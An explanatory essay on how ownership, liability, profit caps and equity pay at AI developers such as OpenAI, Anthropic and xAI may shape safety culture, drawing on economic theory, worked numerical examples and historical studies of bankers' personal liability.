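# How ownership and compensation structures shape safety culture at AI developers

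## What ownership, pay and safety culture mean at an AI company

A company's ownership structure determines who receives its profits and who chooses its directors, while its pay structure determines what staff earn and how closely their earnings follow the company's value. At developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), both may affect safety culture, the shared habits by which an organisation notices hazards, reports them and accepts cost or delay to deal with them. Economists and sociologists have studied for decades how owners affect conduct in banks, hospitals and accounting firms. They have much less evidence from AI companies, most of which are young and several of which changed their ownership in 2025 or 2026.

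The worry is that the people who gain from a risky decision may not be the people who pay when it goes wrong. Suppose a company can release a model in March or spend three more months testing it. The early release would bring in an extra $500 million. It would also add a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, say by helping criminals to shut down hospital computers. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice the gain. But if courts and customers can make the company pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $100 million, and the early release looks like good business. (The numbers are invented.)

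The decision depends a lot on who makes it and what they stand to earn from it. A chief executive with billions of dollars in company shares, an engineer who cannot yet sell hers and a director who owns none would each weigh different gains and losses.

### What safety culture consists of

Specialists have argued about the definition of safety culture since the term came into formal use after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, as Bisbey (2019), in *Safety Culture*, recounted. The International Atomic Energy Agency proposed in 1988 that safety issues at a nuclear plant should get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". The British psychologist James Reason thought this described an ideal and left out the means of reaching it. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, broke the idea into parts that managers could build:

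- In a reporting culture, people are prepared to report errors and near-misses, including their own.
- In a just culture, they trust that an honest report will not bring punishment, and they also know which acts will.
- In a flexible culture, control passes in a crisis to whoever knows most about the problem.
- In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions from its reports and carries out the reforms.

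Together these give the people who run a hazardous system current knowledge of its condition, which is more or less what Reason means by a safety culture.

Getting people to report incidents is hard because reporting takes extra work, they may doubt that management will act and, above all, they fear reprisals. Reason looked at two aviation schemes that had overcome these obstacles. In the United States, pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The regulator, which does, waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and meets a few other conditions. NASA received more than 30,000 reports in 1995. British Airways promised its crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over a reported incident. Its filing rate more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, and the number of reports in the severe and high-risk categories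 fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995.

Those figures are encouraging, but they describe one airline before and after, with no comparison group. Evidence that reporting reduces accidents is generally thin, partly because nobody can count the accidents that reports prevented. In 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 between the world's airlines, although they flew much the same aircraft. Reason attributed most of the difference to safety culture. He may well have been right, but he did not measure culture at those airlines, which also differed in financial resources and national circumstances.

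The flexible part of the scheme draws on research into high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s, researchers studied American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others. They found strict hierarchies that loosened when the pace of work rose. On a carrier deck, for example, a junior sailor who saw a hazard could stop a landing. The AI equivalent would be a tester who can stop a launch that an executive has already scheduled.

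Reason borrowed from the organisational anthropologist Geert Hofstede the view that adults' values are very hard to change deliberately, whereas their shared practices depend on structures and systems, which managers can change. If that is right, ownership and pay, which are structures, could plausibly change what people do at work without changing their values. Reason also held that an ideal safety culture keeps working "regardless of the leadership's personality or current commercial concerns". That is a demanding standard for a company whose leaders own much of it and which must raise tens of billions of dollars to keep going.

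Observers have to infer a company's safety culture from what people do, preferably when putting safety first means giving something up. Signs of a strong culture include a company delaying a launch because a test found a problem, an engineer still having her job a year after reporting an incident she caused, and a safety team's decision standing after it overrules a product manager. Any one of these signs is weak evidence, because it may have another explanation. A launch may be delayed because the chips arrived late, and a rise in incident reports may reflect more incidents or more candour. At British Airways, it apparently reflected more candour.

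### Who gets the profit and who decides

Owning a company usually brings a residual claim and control rights. The residual claim is the right to whatever value is left after the company has paid everyone with a fixed claim, such as lenders and landlords. Control rights are the powers to choose and remove directors and to approve major decisions. An ordinary share carries some of each, but AI companies have separated them to an unusual degree.

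Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed days before the company sold shares to the public, shows how far a company can separate voting power from financial interest. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects most of the directors through shares with no economic rights. The founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through another share that pays nothing, although they also own ordinary stock. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company but have no vote, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

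Outside companies can gain influence through revenue and contracts as well as votes. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg, and a company has reason to avoid antagonizing a partner of that size. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over its financing that their shares do not give them. It adds that having these rights does not mean that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

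### The legal forms

In a professional partnership, the senior practitioners own the firm, share its profits and have traditionally been personally liable for its debts. Law firms, accounting firms and investment banks developed as partnerships. A partner who lets a colleague take a foolish risk may lose personal assets, including her house.

Shareholders in an ordinary corporation have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. When shareholders do not work at the firm, as with public shareholders or private equity funds, the firm has outside ownership. Many technology companies issue two classes of shares, one with many more votes per share than the other, so that the founders can sell most of the company and keep running it.

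A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. Anthropic's stated purpose in its filing is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity". The duty lets directors give up some profit for that purpose but does not fix how much. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both incorporated, only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce this duty, which excludes the people an accident would hurt. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* raised the possibility that some investors would discount the stock because of the company's status as a public benefit corporation.

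A nonprofit has no owners and may not distribute profits, but it can be the parent of a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's operating company and can replace them at any time. The *November update*, an assessment by the campaign coalition Not For Private Gain, adds that the Foundation can halt the release of a model, but that its right to fire directors is not exclusive.

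A nonprofit parent can still have a large financial stake in its company. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held shares in OpenAI worth about $140 billion and rights to further shares worth about $27 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It will also receive significant additional equity if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation can stop a launch, but it would lose money if doing so lowered the company's value.

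A profit cap is a ceiling on what an investor or employee may receive, with any excess going to another party, such as a nonprofit. With a cap of ten times the investment, someone who puts in $10 million can take out at most $100 million. If the stake would otherwise have paid $150 million, the other party gets the remaining $50 million. OpenAI had a profit cap from 2019 until its 2025 restructuring, when it moved to ordinary shares with unlimited returns, as Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* reported.

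### How the staff are paid

AI companies pay much of their staff's earnings in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, gradually. For example, an employee might receive a grant of 48,000 shares that vest monthly over four years. If she resigns after 30 months, she keeps 30,000 shares and normally loses the other 18,000. At $83 a share, the price investors paid in Anthropic's public offering, she would lose about $1.5 million. She would lose the same amount if she were fired, which matters if she is deciding whether to object to something.

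Even vested shares may be hard to sell, because a private company's shares have no public market. Staff often have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which employees and other shareholders can sell some of their shares. The company usually decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. OpenAI's staff are still in this position. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported a confidential filing for a listing in June. In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) still called the listing a potential one. Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026, so its staff can sell them on the open market once any post-listing restrictions expire.

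### Who owns and who controls the main developers

Two of the leading American developers are part of larger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI company xAI in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Musk merges xAI and SpaceX to form $1.2T company* (2026). The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) is the source for Musk's share of SpaceX, and its *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* is the source for Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, represents the Chinese developers. The table gives the latest position known in December 2026, with a date for each entry because holdings change with every funding round.

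| Developer | Who holds the residual claim | Who holds control | Date of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27% (OpenAI); OpenAI Foundation 26% plus a warrant; staff and other investors | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all directors | October 2025, before the 2026 funding rounds |
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%; founders, staff and other investors | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' vote decides the other three (Zinner) | November 2026 |
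| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, mostly outside investors | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half of Alphabet's votes | 2025 |
| Meta | Mostly outside shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, through super-voting shares | 2026 |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders; Musk about 42% | Musk, with about 79% of SpaceX's votes (The Next Web) | April 2026, before SpaceX's planned listing |
| Alibaba | Mostly outside shareholders | The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers, which nominates most directors | 2025; in place since the 2014 listing |

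Outside investors cannot install a board majority of their choosing at any of the six companies. Alibaba's shareholders may vote down a nominee, but the Partnership then names another. Impatient shareholders therefore cannot easily replace a cautious board. Commercial pressure can still come from the need to raise money, from staff whose savings are in company shares, from suppliers and from the founders' own fortunes. The people in control also have very different financial stakes. Musk owns about two-fifths of SpaceX, while Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

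### Three outcomes, and why older industries come in

Ownership and pay could affect safety in several ways, including through mission retention, risk-taking and norm enforcement. Mission retention is how far an organisation keeps acting on its founding purpose when doing so costs money. Evidence of it includes contracts the organisation refused and products it withheld. Risk-taking is how large a chance of harm the organisation accepts in return for gain. A bank's balance sheet shows some of this risk, but at an AI developer one has to look at how much testing comes before a release and what happens when a test goes badly. Norm enforcement is colleagues checking, correcting, reporting or expelling those who break the organisation's standards.

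Ownership, pay and safety culture can vary independently. A charitable hospital can keep its purpose for a century and still tolerate a dangerous surgeon. Partners in a law firm may watch one another closely, but only to check how many hours each bills.

No comparison of AI companies isolates the effect of ownership. The six developers in the table also differ in size, age, country, founders and products, so any difference in their conduct has more possible explanations than there are companies to compare. Their structures are also new, and a safeguard can look sound for a year only because nothing has tested it. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026, xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February, and OpenAI's present form dates from October 2025.

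The effects of ownership are easier to study in older industries, which have more companies and longer histories than AI. Dozens of investment banks and advertising agencies sold themselves to outside owners at different times, and some left records from before and after the sale. Legislatures changed owners' liability in some places but not in neighboring ones, and investors bought some nursing homes but not others.

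Some of these findings should apply to AI companies better than others. A partner in an old investment bank who made bad bets lost her own money, and her clients could leave. An AI accident could harm people who never dealt with the company, so findings about how owners treat risks to their own wealth are an unreliable guide to how they will treat risks to strangers. Findings about whether colleagues speak up should apply better, because an engineer with unvested shares could lose money by speaking up, much as a banker with an unpaid bonus could.

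## What economic theory predicts about owners and risk

Owners take more risk when somebody else bears the losses. Most of the economic theory on the subject concerns who bears those losses and whether they can do anything about it. The basic model comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976). They imagined an entrepreneur who puts $10,000 into a firm and borrows $100 million. He would favour ventures with an enormous payoff and very little chance of success, because he would keep most of the winnings while the lenders bore most of the losses.

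### Limited liability and other people's losses

A firm that owes its lenders 100 might choose between two projects. The safe one pays 120 for certain. The risky one pays either 240 or nothing, with equal odds, so it is also worth 120 on average. With the safe project, the lenders get their 100 and the owner keeps 20. With the risky one, the owner has an even chance of keeping 140, which is worth 70 on average, and the lenders can expect only 50. The gamble creates no value but moves an average of 50 from the lenders to the owner. In Jensen and Meckling's version, the owner promises the safe project, sells the bonds and then switches to the risky one.

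Lenders who expect a company's owners to take risks at their expense can refuse the loan, charge more interest or pay to monitor the company. Jensen and Meckling write that limited liability shifts risk without eliminating it. Creditors take on the risk of bankruptcy and charge higher interest in return. Strangers whom an AI accident could hurt have no such agreement with the developer, so they cannot charge it more for a riskier release.

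Unlimited liability would give owners a reason to watch one another. If every shareholder of General Motors were liable for its debts, each would want to keep track of what the company owed and how rich the other shareholders were. Jensen and Meckling thought that this monitoring could easily cost more than it was worth in a company with so many owners. It should cost much less among a dozen partners who work on the same corridor.

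In economic theory, if one person owned and ran the whole firm, the waste that comes from managers spending other people's money would disappear. That would settle the conflict between managers and shareholders, but it would not protect people outside the firm from harm it might cause.

### Why partners might check one another

In a firm of *N* equal partners, each bears only 1/*N* of a loss his carelessness causes and gets only 1/*N* of the benefit of preventing a loss someone else would cause. Economists call this the free-rider problem. In *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, Kandel and Lazear (1992) explained how profit-sharing could still motivate partners through peer pressure, which includes shame, guilt, norms and mutual monitoring. Sharing profits gives colleagues a reason to apply this pressure, since one person's carelessness lowers everyone's income.

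A partner's financial reason to confront a careless colleague weakens as the firm grows. Suppose one partner's sloppy work will cost the firm $100,000, and each colleague would pay $5,000 to avoid the unpleasantness of confronting him. In a firm of five, each partner stands to lose $20,000, so somebody will probably speak up. With 20 partners, each one's loss equals the $5,000 they would pay to avoid the confrontation, and with 500 it is only $200. *Profit Sharing and Monitoring in Partnerships* (Huddart and Liang, 2005) considers two ways to limit shirking, keeping the partnership small and investing in monitoring. Guilt may also persist after the financial motive fades, because people can feel it even when nobody is watching.

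Shared profits could make employees vigilant even at an AI company with thousands of them, because the company may be so valuable that even a tiny stake matters. An employee who owns a hundred-thousandth of it loses $100,000 if an accident takes $10 billion off its value. But she also loses $10,000 if a colleague's objection costs the company a $1 billion product launch. Delayed launches are far more common than serious accidents, and everyone can see who caused the delay, so peer pressure could easily fall on the person who objects.

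### Partnership as a promise of quality

Ownership can also affect whom a firm hires. In *A Theory of Partnerships*, Levin and Tadelis (2002) wanted to explain why partnerships were common in law, accounting and consulting but rare in most other industries. In their model, a corporation hires anyone who would bring in more than her wage, whereas partners who split profits equally admit only people who would raise the average share. For example, ten partners who share $3 million would reject a candidate who would bring in $200,000 but could earn only $150,000 elsewhere, because splitting $3.2 million eleven ways would cut each share from $300,000 to about $291,000. A corporation could pay her $150,000 and gain $50,000.

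This makes partnerships too selective in hiring when clients can see exactly what they are buying. In many professions they cannot, so the model assumes that clients discover a firm's true quality only some of the time and otherwise pay for the quality they expect. A firm that lowers its hiring standards then escapes part of the penalty, so both corporations and partnerships lower them. The corporation's standards were right before and are now too low, but the partnership's were too high, so lowering them is at first an improvement.

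The effect can be large. Suppose there are 100 candidates whose work is worth between 0 and 100, spread evenly, and each could earn 50 elsewhere. The firm has fixed costs of 500. If clients always recognise quality, a corporation hires everyone above 50 and makes a profit of 750, while a partnership admits only those above 68 and makes 581 (after subtracting what its partners could have earned elsewhere). If clients recognise quality only 40% of the time, the corporation's cutoff falls to 29 and its profit to 520, while the partnership's cutoff falls to 50 and its profit rises to 750. Clients cannot watch the hiring, but they can infer something about it from the fact that the firm is a partnership.

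Partnership-like AI companies would not necessarily be safer, even though customers probably find the safety of an AI model at least as hard to judge as a lawyer's advice. Quality in this theory means whatever the client is willing to pay for. A customer annoyed by a model's refusals would see weaker safeguards as an improvement, and selective partners would have good reason to provide them.

Equal sharing is also fragile. If other employers can identify the best partners and pay them what they are worth, those partners may leave, and the partnership can break up. A buyer may offer to turn the firm into a corporation, and senior partners close to retirement may accept at their juniors' expense. Levin and Tadelis thought competition for talent helped explain why law firms moved away from equal shares and why nearly all the major American investment banks had sold themselves to outside investors.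 An AI company that competes for a few famous researchers would probably struggle to share its profits equally for long.

### Stakes that partners cannot sell early

In *Partnership firms, reputation and human capital*, Morrison and Wilhelm (2004) argued that partners look after their firm's reputation for decades because their stakes are hard to sell. Hiring good people does not ensure this. No contract can make a senior banker teach his juniors well, and clients cannot observe whether he does, so they pay according to the firm's reputation. A partner has to stay until clients have found out how good he is and the firm's reputation has adjusted. An unskilled person would therefore do badly as a partner, because his work would reduce the value of his stake before he could leave. A skilled partner has a reason to train his juniors because he will one day need competent successors to buy him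 out.

Krause (2024), in the lecture slides *Viability of partnerships*, works through a similar bargain from the junior's side. Associates accept less than they earn for the firm in return for a chance of becoming partners. For example, an associate might bring in 100 and receive 60. Later she has a one-in-four chance of a partnership that pays 400 after the cost of mentoring her own juniors, and otherwise she earns 100. Ignoring the delay, a quarter chance of an extra 300 is worth 75, which is more than the 40 she gives up at the start, so she accepts. She also has a strong reason not to annoy the partner who will choose among the four associates, which may discourage her from reporting errors.

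Morrison and Wilhelm argued in *Two Modes of Investment Banking* (2019) that new skills changed this arrangement. Computing and financial engineering let bankers write into contracts much of what clients had once taken on trust. A banker could take these skills to any employer with enough capital. She might even gain by experimenting on her clients, since she would keep the skill she acquired while the firm's reputation suffered. In *The demise of investment-banking partnerships*, they offered this kind of technological change as a reason why the banks went public in waves after 1970. A machine-learning researcher's skills and reputation are probably at least as portable as a derivatives trader's.

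Economic theory gives no general reason to think that locking up an employee's shares makes her careful. A partner in an old professional partnership could not cash in until clients had learned the quality of his work, and he sold his stake to colleagues who had seen that work from the inside. An AI developer's employee whose shares vest over four years may then sell them to investors who know much less than she does about the product's faults. If a serious flaw takes ten years to appear, she may have sold every share by then.

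### Giving up the right to take the profit

A founder can also reassure people by promising never to take the profits. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that nonprofits exist because of "contractual failure", in which customers or donors cannot write a contract that protects them. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) builds a simple model on his ideas.

In the model, the founder collects the price first and chooses the quality afterwards, and no court can verify what she delivers. Cutting quality saves money, but it also hurts her personally, for example by damaging her reputation or making her uneasy about cheating people. The founder of an ordinary company keeps all the money she saves, while the founder of a nonprofit has to spend it inside the organisation, perhaps on better offices or longer holidays, which she values less than cash.

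Let *d* be what a dollar of such perks is worth to her, which is less than 1. Let *b* be her personal cost for each unit of quality she withholds, and let *c*′(*q*) be the cost of producing one more unit. The for-profit founder raises quality until *c*′(*q*) = *b*, while the nonprofit founder raises it until *d* × *c*′(*q*) = *b*, or *c*′(*q*) = *b*/*d*. Because each extra unit of quality costs more than the one before, the nonprofit produces higher quality. If the cost of an extra unit rises in proportion to quality and a dollar of perks is worth 50 cents to her, the nonprofit's quality is twice the for-profit's.

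But if *b* is zero, *b*/*d* is also zero, and the nonprofit founder cuts quality just as far as the for-profit one. The ban on distributing profits only adds weight to whatever conscience and concern for reputation a founder already has.

The economist Patrick Warren suggests in *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives* that perks may also lose their value faster than cash as a manager accumulates them. A manager who already has a splendid office gains little from improving it, so an extra million dollars should tempt the manager of a rich nonprofit less than the manager of a poor one. This is encouraging for a nonprofit that controls a successful AI company, provided that nobody can ever turn the money into personal wealth.

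Glaeser and Shleifer noted that the nonprofit commitment works only if the founder cannot later convert the organisation into a company and take the profits. They also concluded that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, because perks are a poor substitute for large amounts of cash. A nonprofit that unexpectedly came to own one of the world's most valuable technologies would therefore face strong pressure to convert. OpenAI's successive structures are the obvious case to examine.

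A nonprofit can reassure buyers even when the seller is a for-profit business. The Gemological Institute of America, for example, is a nonprofit that certifies stones for for-profit diamond merchants. Glaeser and Shleifer presumed that it is a nonprofit partly to assure buyers that the merchants could not easily corrupt it. By the same reasoning, a nonprofit tester could make an AI company's safety claims more believable without any change in who owns the company.

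### Pay for what is easy to measure

Strong incentives can cause similar trouble inside a firm, as the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in a 1991 model that Glaeser and Shleifer drew on. In the model, an employee divides her effort between a task her employer can measure and one it cannot. If both are equally tiring, she will do some of each only when an extra hour on either brings her the same return. A bigger bonus for the measured task draws some or all of her effort away from the other.

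Suppose an engineer expects a $50 bonus for each hour she spends finishing features and $5 for each hour she spends looking for dangerous behaviour that probably is not there. Unless she cares about the danger for its own sake, she will not look for it at all. Her employer may do better to drop the bonus and pay her a flat salary, even though she will then have less financial reason to work hard. A bonus for safety work is hard to design because the employer must tie it to something countable, and an engineer paid extra for each hazard she reports can report many trivial ones.

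Staff with large shareholdings may neglect safety for much the same reason as staff with bonuses for shipping features. A company's share price should reflect everything that affects its value, but investors can price only what they know about. They see revenue and user numbers, and they rarely hear about an accident that careful testing prevented.

### A worked example of liability and profit caps

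If the owners of an AI company wait until testing is complete, they get 100. If they release early, they get 200 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 they get nothing and outsiders lose 2,000. The owners' expected gain from releasing early is 0.9 × 200 = 180, so they release early. The outsiders' expected loss is 0.1 × 2,000 = 200, so the total expected value of releasing early is −20, which is 120 less than the value of waiting.

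Personal liability and profit caps change what the owners expect:

| Owners' position | Expected value of early release to them | Their choice |
|---|---|---|
| No personal liability and no cap | 0.9 × 200 = 180 | Release |
| Liable for 500 of personal wealth | 180 − 0.1 × 500 = 130 | Release |
| Liable for 1,000 of personal wealth | 180 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 80 | Wait |
| Profit cap of 110 | 0.9 × 110 = 99 | Wait |
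| Profit cap of 10,000 | 0.9 × 200 = 180 | Release |

Liability changes the decision once the owners stand to lose more than 800, which is well short of the full harm. But they must have that much to lose, because a court that orders people with 500 to pay 2,000 can collect only 500. If the figures were in billions of dollars, the owners would need more than $800 billion of their own at risk. They must also expect the court to hold them responsible. If the victims have only an even chance of proving what caused the harm, owners with 1,000 at stake will behave like owners with 500 and release.

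This arithmetic assumes that owners care only about averages. A partner who might lose her house would probably give the bad case extra weight, and she might wait with only 500 at stake. An investor who has spread his savings thinly across a hundred companies is closer to the owner in the table.

A cap reduces what owners gain from success. In this example, any cap below about 111 makes waiting the better choice for them. A cap of 10,000 is fifty times the most they can hope to receive, so it would affect them only if the company did far better than anyone in the example expects. A cap that sounds strict when a company is small may therefore have no effect for years. Investors who have nearly reached their cap may also be more cautious than those who have just bought in.

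If a nonprofit has a right to any money above a cap of 110, it would get 90 if an early release succeeded, or 81 on average. It would get nothing if the company waited. If the nonprofit also makes the decision, the cap has moved the incentive to release early from the investors to the body whose job is to restrain them. The nonprofit would still wait if it counted even half of the outsiders' expected loss of 200, because 100 is more than 81.

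Glaeser and Shleifer's mechanism applies here too. Suppose an early release has a 10% chance of causing an accident, which would be as bad for the person in charge, through guilt or disgrace, as losing 500. If she can keep the profits, releasing early is worth 180 − 50 = 130 to her and waiting is worth 100, so she releases. If she runs a nonprofit and values a dollar of its profit at 50 cents, releasing early is worth 90 − 50 = 40 and waiting is worth 50, so she waits, even though she cares no more about an accident than before.

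### What partners and nonprofit managers may want instead

Partners protect their income, which sometimes involves protecting the public. The bankers in Morrison and Wilhelm's account cared about their reputation with companies and investors who would deal with them again. In the example, a partnership would release early, just as a corporation would, if the outsiders who lose 2,000 could not sue and had no influence over the firm's customers. Some clients may also pay a firm to help them in ways that harm the public.

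Nonprofit managers may want things other than money. Powerful shareholders and the threat of takeover constrain managers at ordinary companies. Nonprofits have only their boards, which rarely answer to anyone outside, as Glaeser pointed out in *The Governance of Not-for-Profit Firms*. He expected many nonprofits to end up resembling workers' cooperatives, constrained mainly by the need to compete in outside markets. The staff of an AI laboratory might well want more computing power and the prestige of reaching a milestone first, and both can be reasons to hurry. If a successful early release would bring the nonprofit manager in the example prestige worth 60, the expected value of releasing rises by 54 to 94. Waiting is worth only 50 to her, so she releases.

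### When a rival may release first

So far, the owners could wait without losing the market. Now suppose a rival has a 40% chance of releasing during the extra testing, and that a company that waited would then get nothing. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 instead of 100. If everything else stays the same, all the safeguards that worked before now fail. Owners liable for 1,000 still expect 80 from an early release, which is now more than they expect from waiting. Owners with a cap of 110 expect 99 from an early release. The nonprofit manager without the prestige motive values releasing at 40 and waiting at 30.

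More liability could restore the owners' caution, but they would need to have over 1,200 at stake instead of 800. A lower cap would not help at all. With a cap of 50, for example, waiting gives the owners a 60% chance of 50 and releasing gives them a 90% chance of it. The cap has taken away the prize for gambling, but for the owners waiting has become the bigger gamble. (If the rival would take only some of the customers, so that waiting was worth a certain 60, a cap below about 67 would still work.)

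Waiting is still better for everyone taken together if the rival's product is harmless. If it is just as dangerous, waiting still lowers the chance of an accident. For example, if each release has an independent 10% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one is 19% with both releases and 10% with only the rival's. The company's managers may argue that holding back protects nobody because the rival will cause the accident anyway, but that overstates how likely the rival is to cause one.

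Jensen and Meckling argued that competition need not eliminate badly run firms, because a firm does not lose its market to rivals that are just as badly run. Costly caution should likewise survive competition if the rivals are cautious too. If both companies in the example had to complete their testing, waiting would again be worth 100 to each, and liability for 1,000 or a cap of 110 would again be enough to make the owners wait.

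## Natural experiments on personal liability and risk-taking

If owners shift risk onto others when they can, as the theory predicts, people with more of their own wealth at stake should run safer firms. This is hard to test because firms usually choose how much their owners can lose. Suppose ten audit firms accept unlimited liability and have fewer scandals than ten that refuse it. Liability may have made the partners careful, or only careful people may have been willing to accept it.

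A natural experiment avoids this problem because an event outside the firms' control, such as a new law, changes the position of some people but not of similar people, much as random assignment would. The big investment banks' decisions to go public in the 1980s do not qualify, because the banks chose to sell their shares and did so while governments were deregulating finance, which could also explain why they took more risk.

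### Bankers who married before and after a change in the law

Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used the wedding dates of New England bankers as a much better test. They studied national banks between 1867 and 1880, when a bank's president was often its most important shareholder. In the hundred or so cases with records, presidents owned an average of 20% of their banks. They received a flat salary and no bonus. Their shares carried double liability, so if the bank failed, the regulator could make a shareholder who had put in $1,000 pay up to another $1,000 to the creditors.

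The amount the regulator could collect depended on the president's marriage. Under common law, a husband owned his wife's property, apart from land, and his creditors could seize it. Between 1844 and 1862, all six New England states passed laws protecting a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married afterwards.

The researchers gave an example in an article for VoxEU. A banker with $100 marries a woman with $100 and puts $75 into his bank, which fails. If they married before the law, the regulator can demand another $75 from the couple's remaining $125. If they married after it, the regulator can take only the $25 the banker has left, and his wife keeps her $100.

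Two bank presidents in the same Massachusetts county could therefore have very different amounts to lose, despite facing the same regulator and the same economy, because one had married in 1854 and the other in 1856. The protected bankers, those who married after the law, were about ten years younger on average. To account for this difference, the researchers compared men of similar age who had first married at a similar age. This was possible because the states had acted at different times. They found no sign that bankers had delayed their weddings to gain protection. Nearly half of the protected men had remarried after their first wife died, which has no obvious connection with an appetite for risk.

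The working-paper version, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2018), has the detailed estimates. The ranges in the table depend on which characteristics of the banker and his district the researchers held constant.

| Measure | Average bank | Difference if the president was protected |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities per $100 of capital, before the 1873 panic | $134 | $7 to $10 more |
| Bad loans written down before the panic, as a share of all loans | Under 0.5% | 0.4 to 0.5 points less |
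| Loans above the legal limit for one borrower, at their peak after 1873 | 6% of 1873 loans | 3 to 4 points more |
| Mortgages, which the banks could not legally make, at their peak after 1873 | 4% of 1873 loans | 2 to 3 points more |
| Total earnings, 1873–1878 | 26% of 1873 capital | 3 to 5 points less |
| Deposits, 1873–1878 | Almost unchanged | 11% to 13% lower |
| Loans outstanding, 1873–1878 | Down about 10% | A further 7% to 11% lower |

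None of these differences is enormous, but almost all are in the same direction. The protected bankers borrowed more. They had about as many overdue loans as the others but were slower to write them down, which let them keep paying dividends. The evidence on write-downs is the weakest because most banks wrote down nothing in a typical year, so chance could more easily have produced the pattern. Higher borrowing explained only about a tenth of the protected banks' worse results in the depression, so most of the damage presumably came from which loans they made and how they reacted to the panic.

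The differences in borrowing and in losses during the depression were largest among the men who gained most from the new laws, those with relatively rich wives. This pattern is hard to explain if the protected bankers took more risk only because they belonged to a more reckless generation.

Some of the illegal lending involved deception. Three banks in Providence, Rhode Island, all with protected presidents, lent huge sums to one textile manufacturer and recorded the loans as safe commercial paper. When the manufacturer went bankrupt after the panic, it emerged that the loans were backed by real estate and broke the rules on both size and security. The banks had to write off around 80% of their loans.

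Elijah Drew founded a bank in Boston in 1872 and ignored his examiner's warnings about bad loans and low reserves. His wife inherited $250,000 the following year. The bank collapsed in 1877 and the regulator claimed $140,000 from Drew, but it recovered nothing because his hotel was mortgaged for more than it was worth. Mrs. Drew had promised to support the bank, but she withdrew the offer when she learned how large the losses were, and then claimed some of her husband's remaining assets as her own.

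Safer banks might also have lent too little to local industry. Koudijs and colleagues checked whether about 900 manufacturers had installed steam engines by 1870, since an engine was expensive and a firm would usually need credit to buy one. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but it made no difference whether protected or unprotected presidents controlled that capital. The researchers therefore found no gain in investment to offset the losses, though they called the evidence suggestive, and it covers only one technology at one date.

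Double liability did not make the other directors vigilant. Each had to own shares that carried it, yet government examiners constantly complained that boards left everything to the president. One examiner described a board as "a myth, almost dummies". Liability seems to have restrained the president without giving the other directors enough reason to check him.

### Shareholders who could lose twice their money

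Most American states imposed double liability on the shareholders of the banks they regulated, but some limited shareholders' losses to their investment. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to study the Great Depression. It compares about 4,200 banks of similar size in neighbouring states, such as Connecticut and Massachusetts, within the same Federal Reserve district.

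Banks whose shareholders had ordinary limited liability got into trouble 29% more often than banks with double liability. For every 100 double-liability banks that got into trouble, about 129 would have done so in an equally large group with limited liability. Limited-liability banks were also 20% more likely to suspend business permanently and 69% more likely to need a buyer, which was a common end for a failing bank.

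The researchers checked whether one state's economy had simply been weaker than its neighbour's by using national banks, which had double liability everywhere, as a comparison, and the result held. The study also has an advantage over studies of capital requirements. A bank with more capital can survive a larger loss, so it may fail less often even if its managers are no more careful. Double-liability payments arrived only after a bank had failed, so they could not have prevented the failure. If double liability worked, it must have done so by changing how people behaved beforehand.

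Earlier research was less consistent. In 2001 the economist Richard Grossman, using statewide totals, found that states with limited liability had fewer bank failures during crises, including the one in 1930. Aldunate and colleagues had records for individual banks and matched them more closely, so their result probably deserves more weight. But it is based on only eight pairs of neighbouring areas.

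In 1928 the banks with limited liability had not borrowed more or held less cash than the others, so an outsider comparing published figures before the crash would have had little reason to prefer either group. Either the limited-liability banks had already made riskier loans, which a balance sheet does not show, or they gambled after the first losses.

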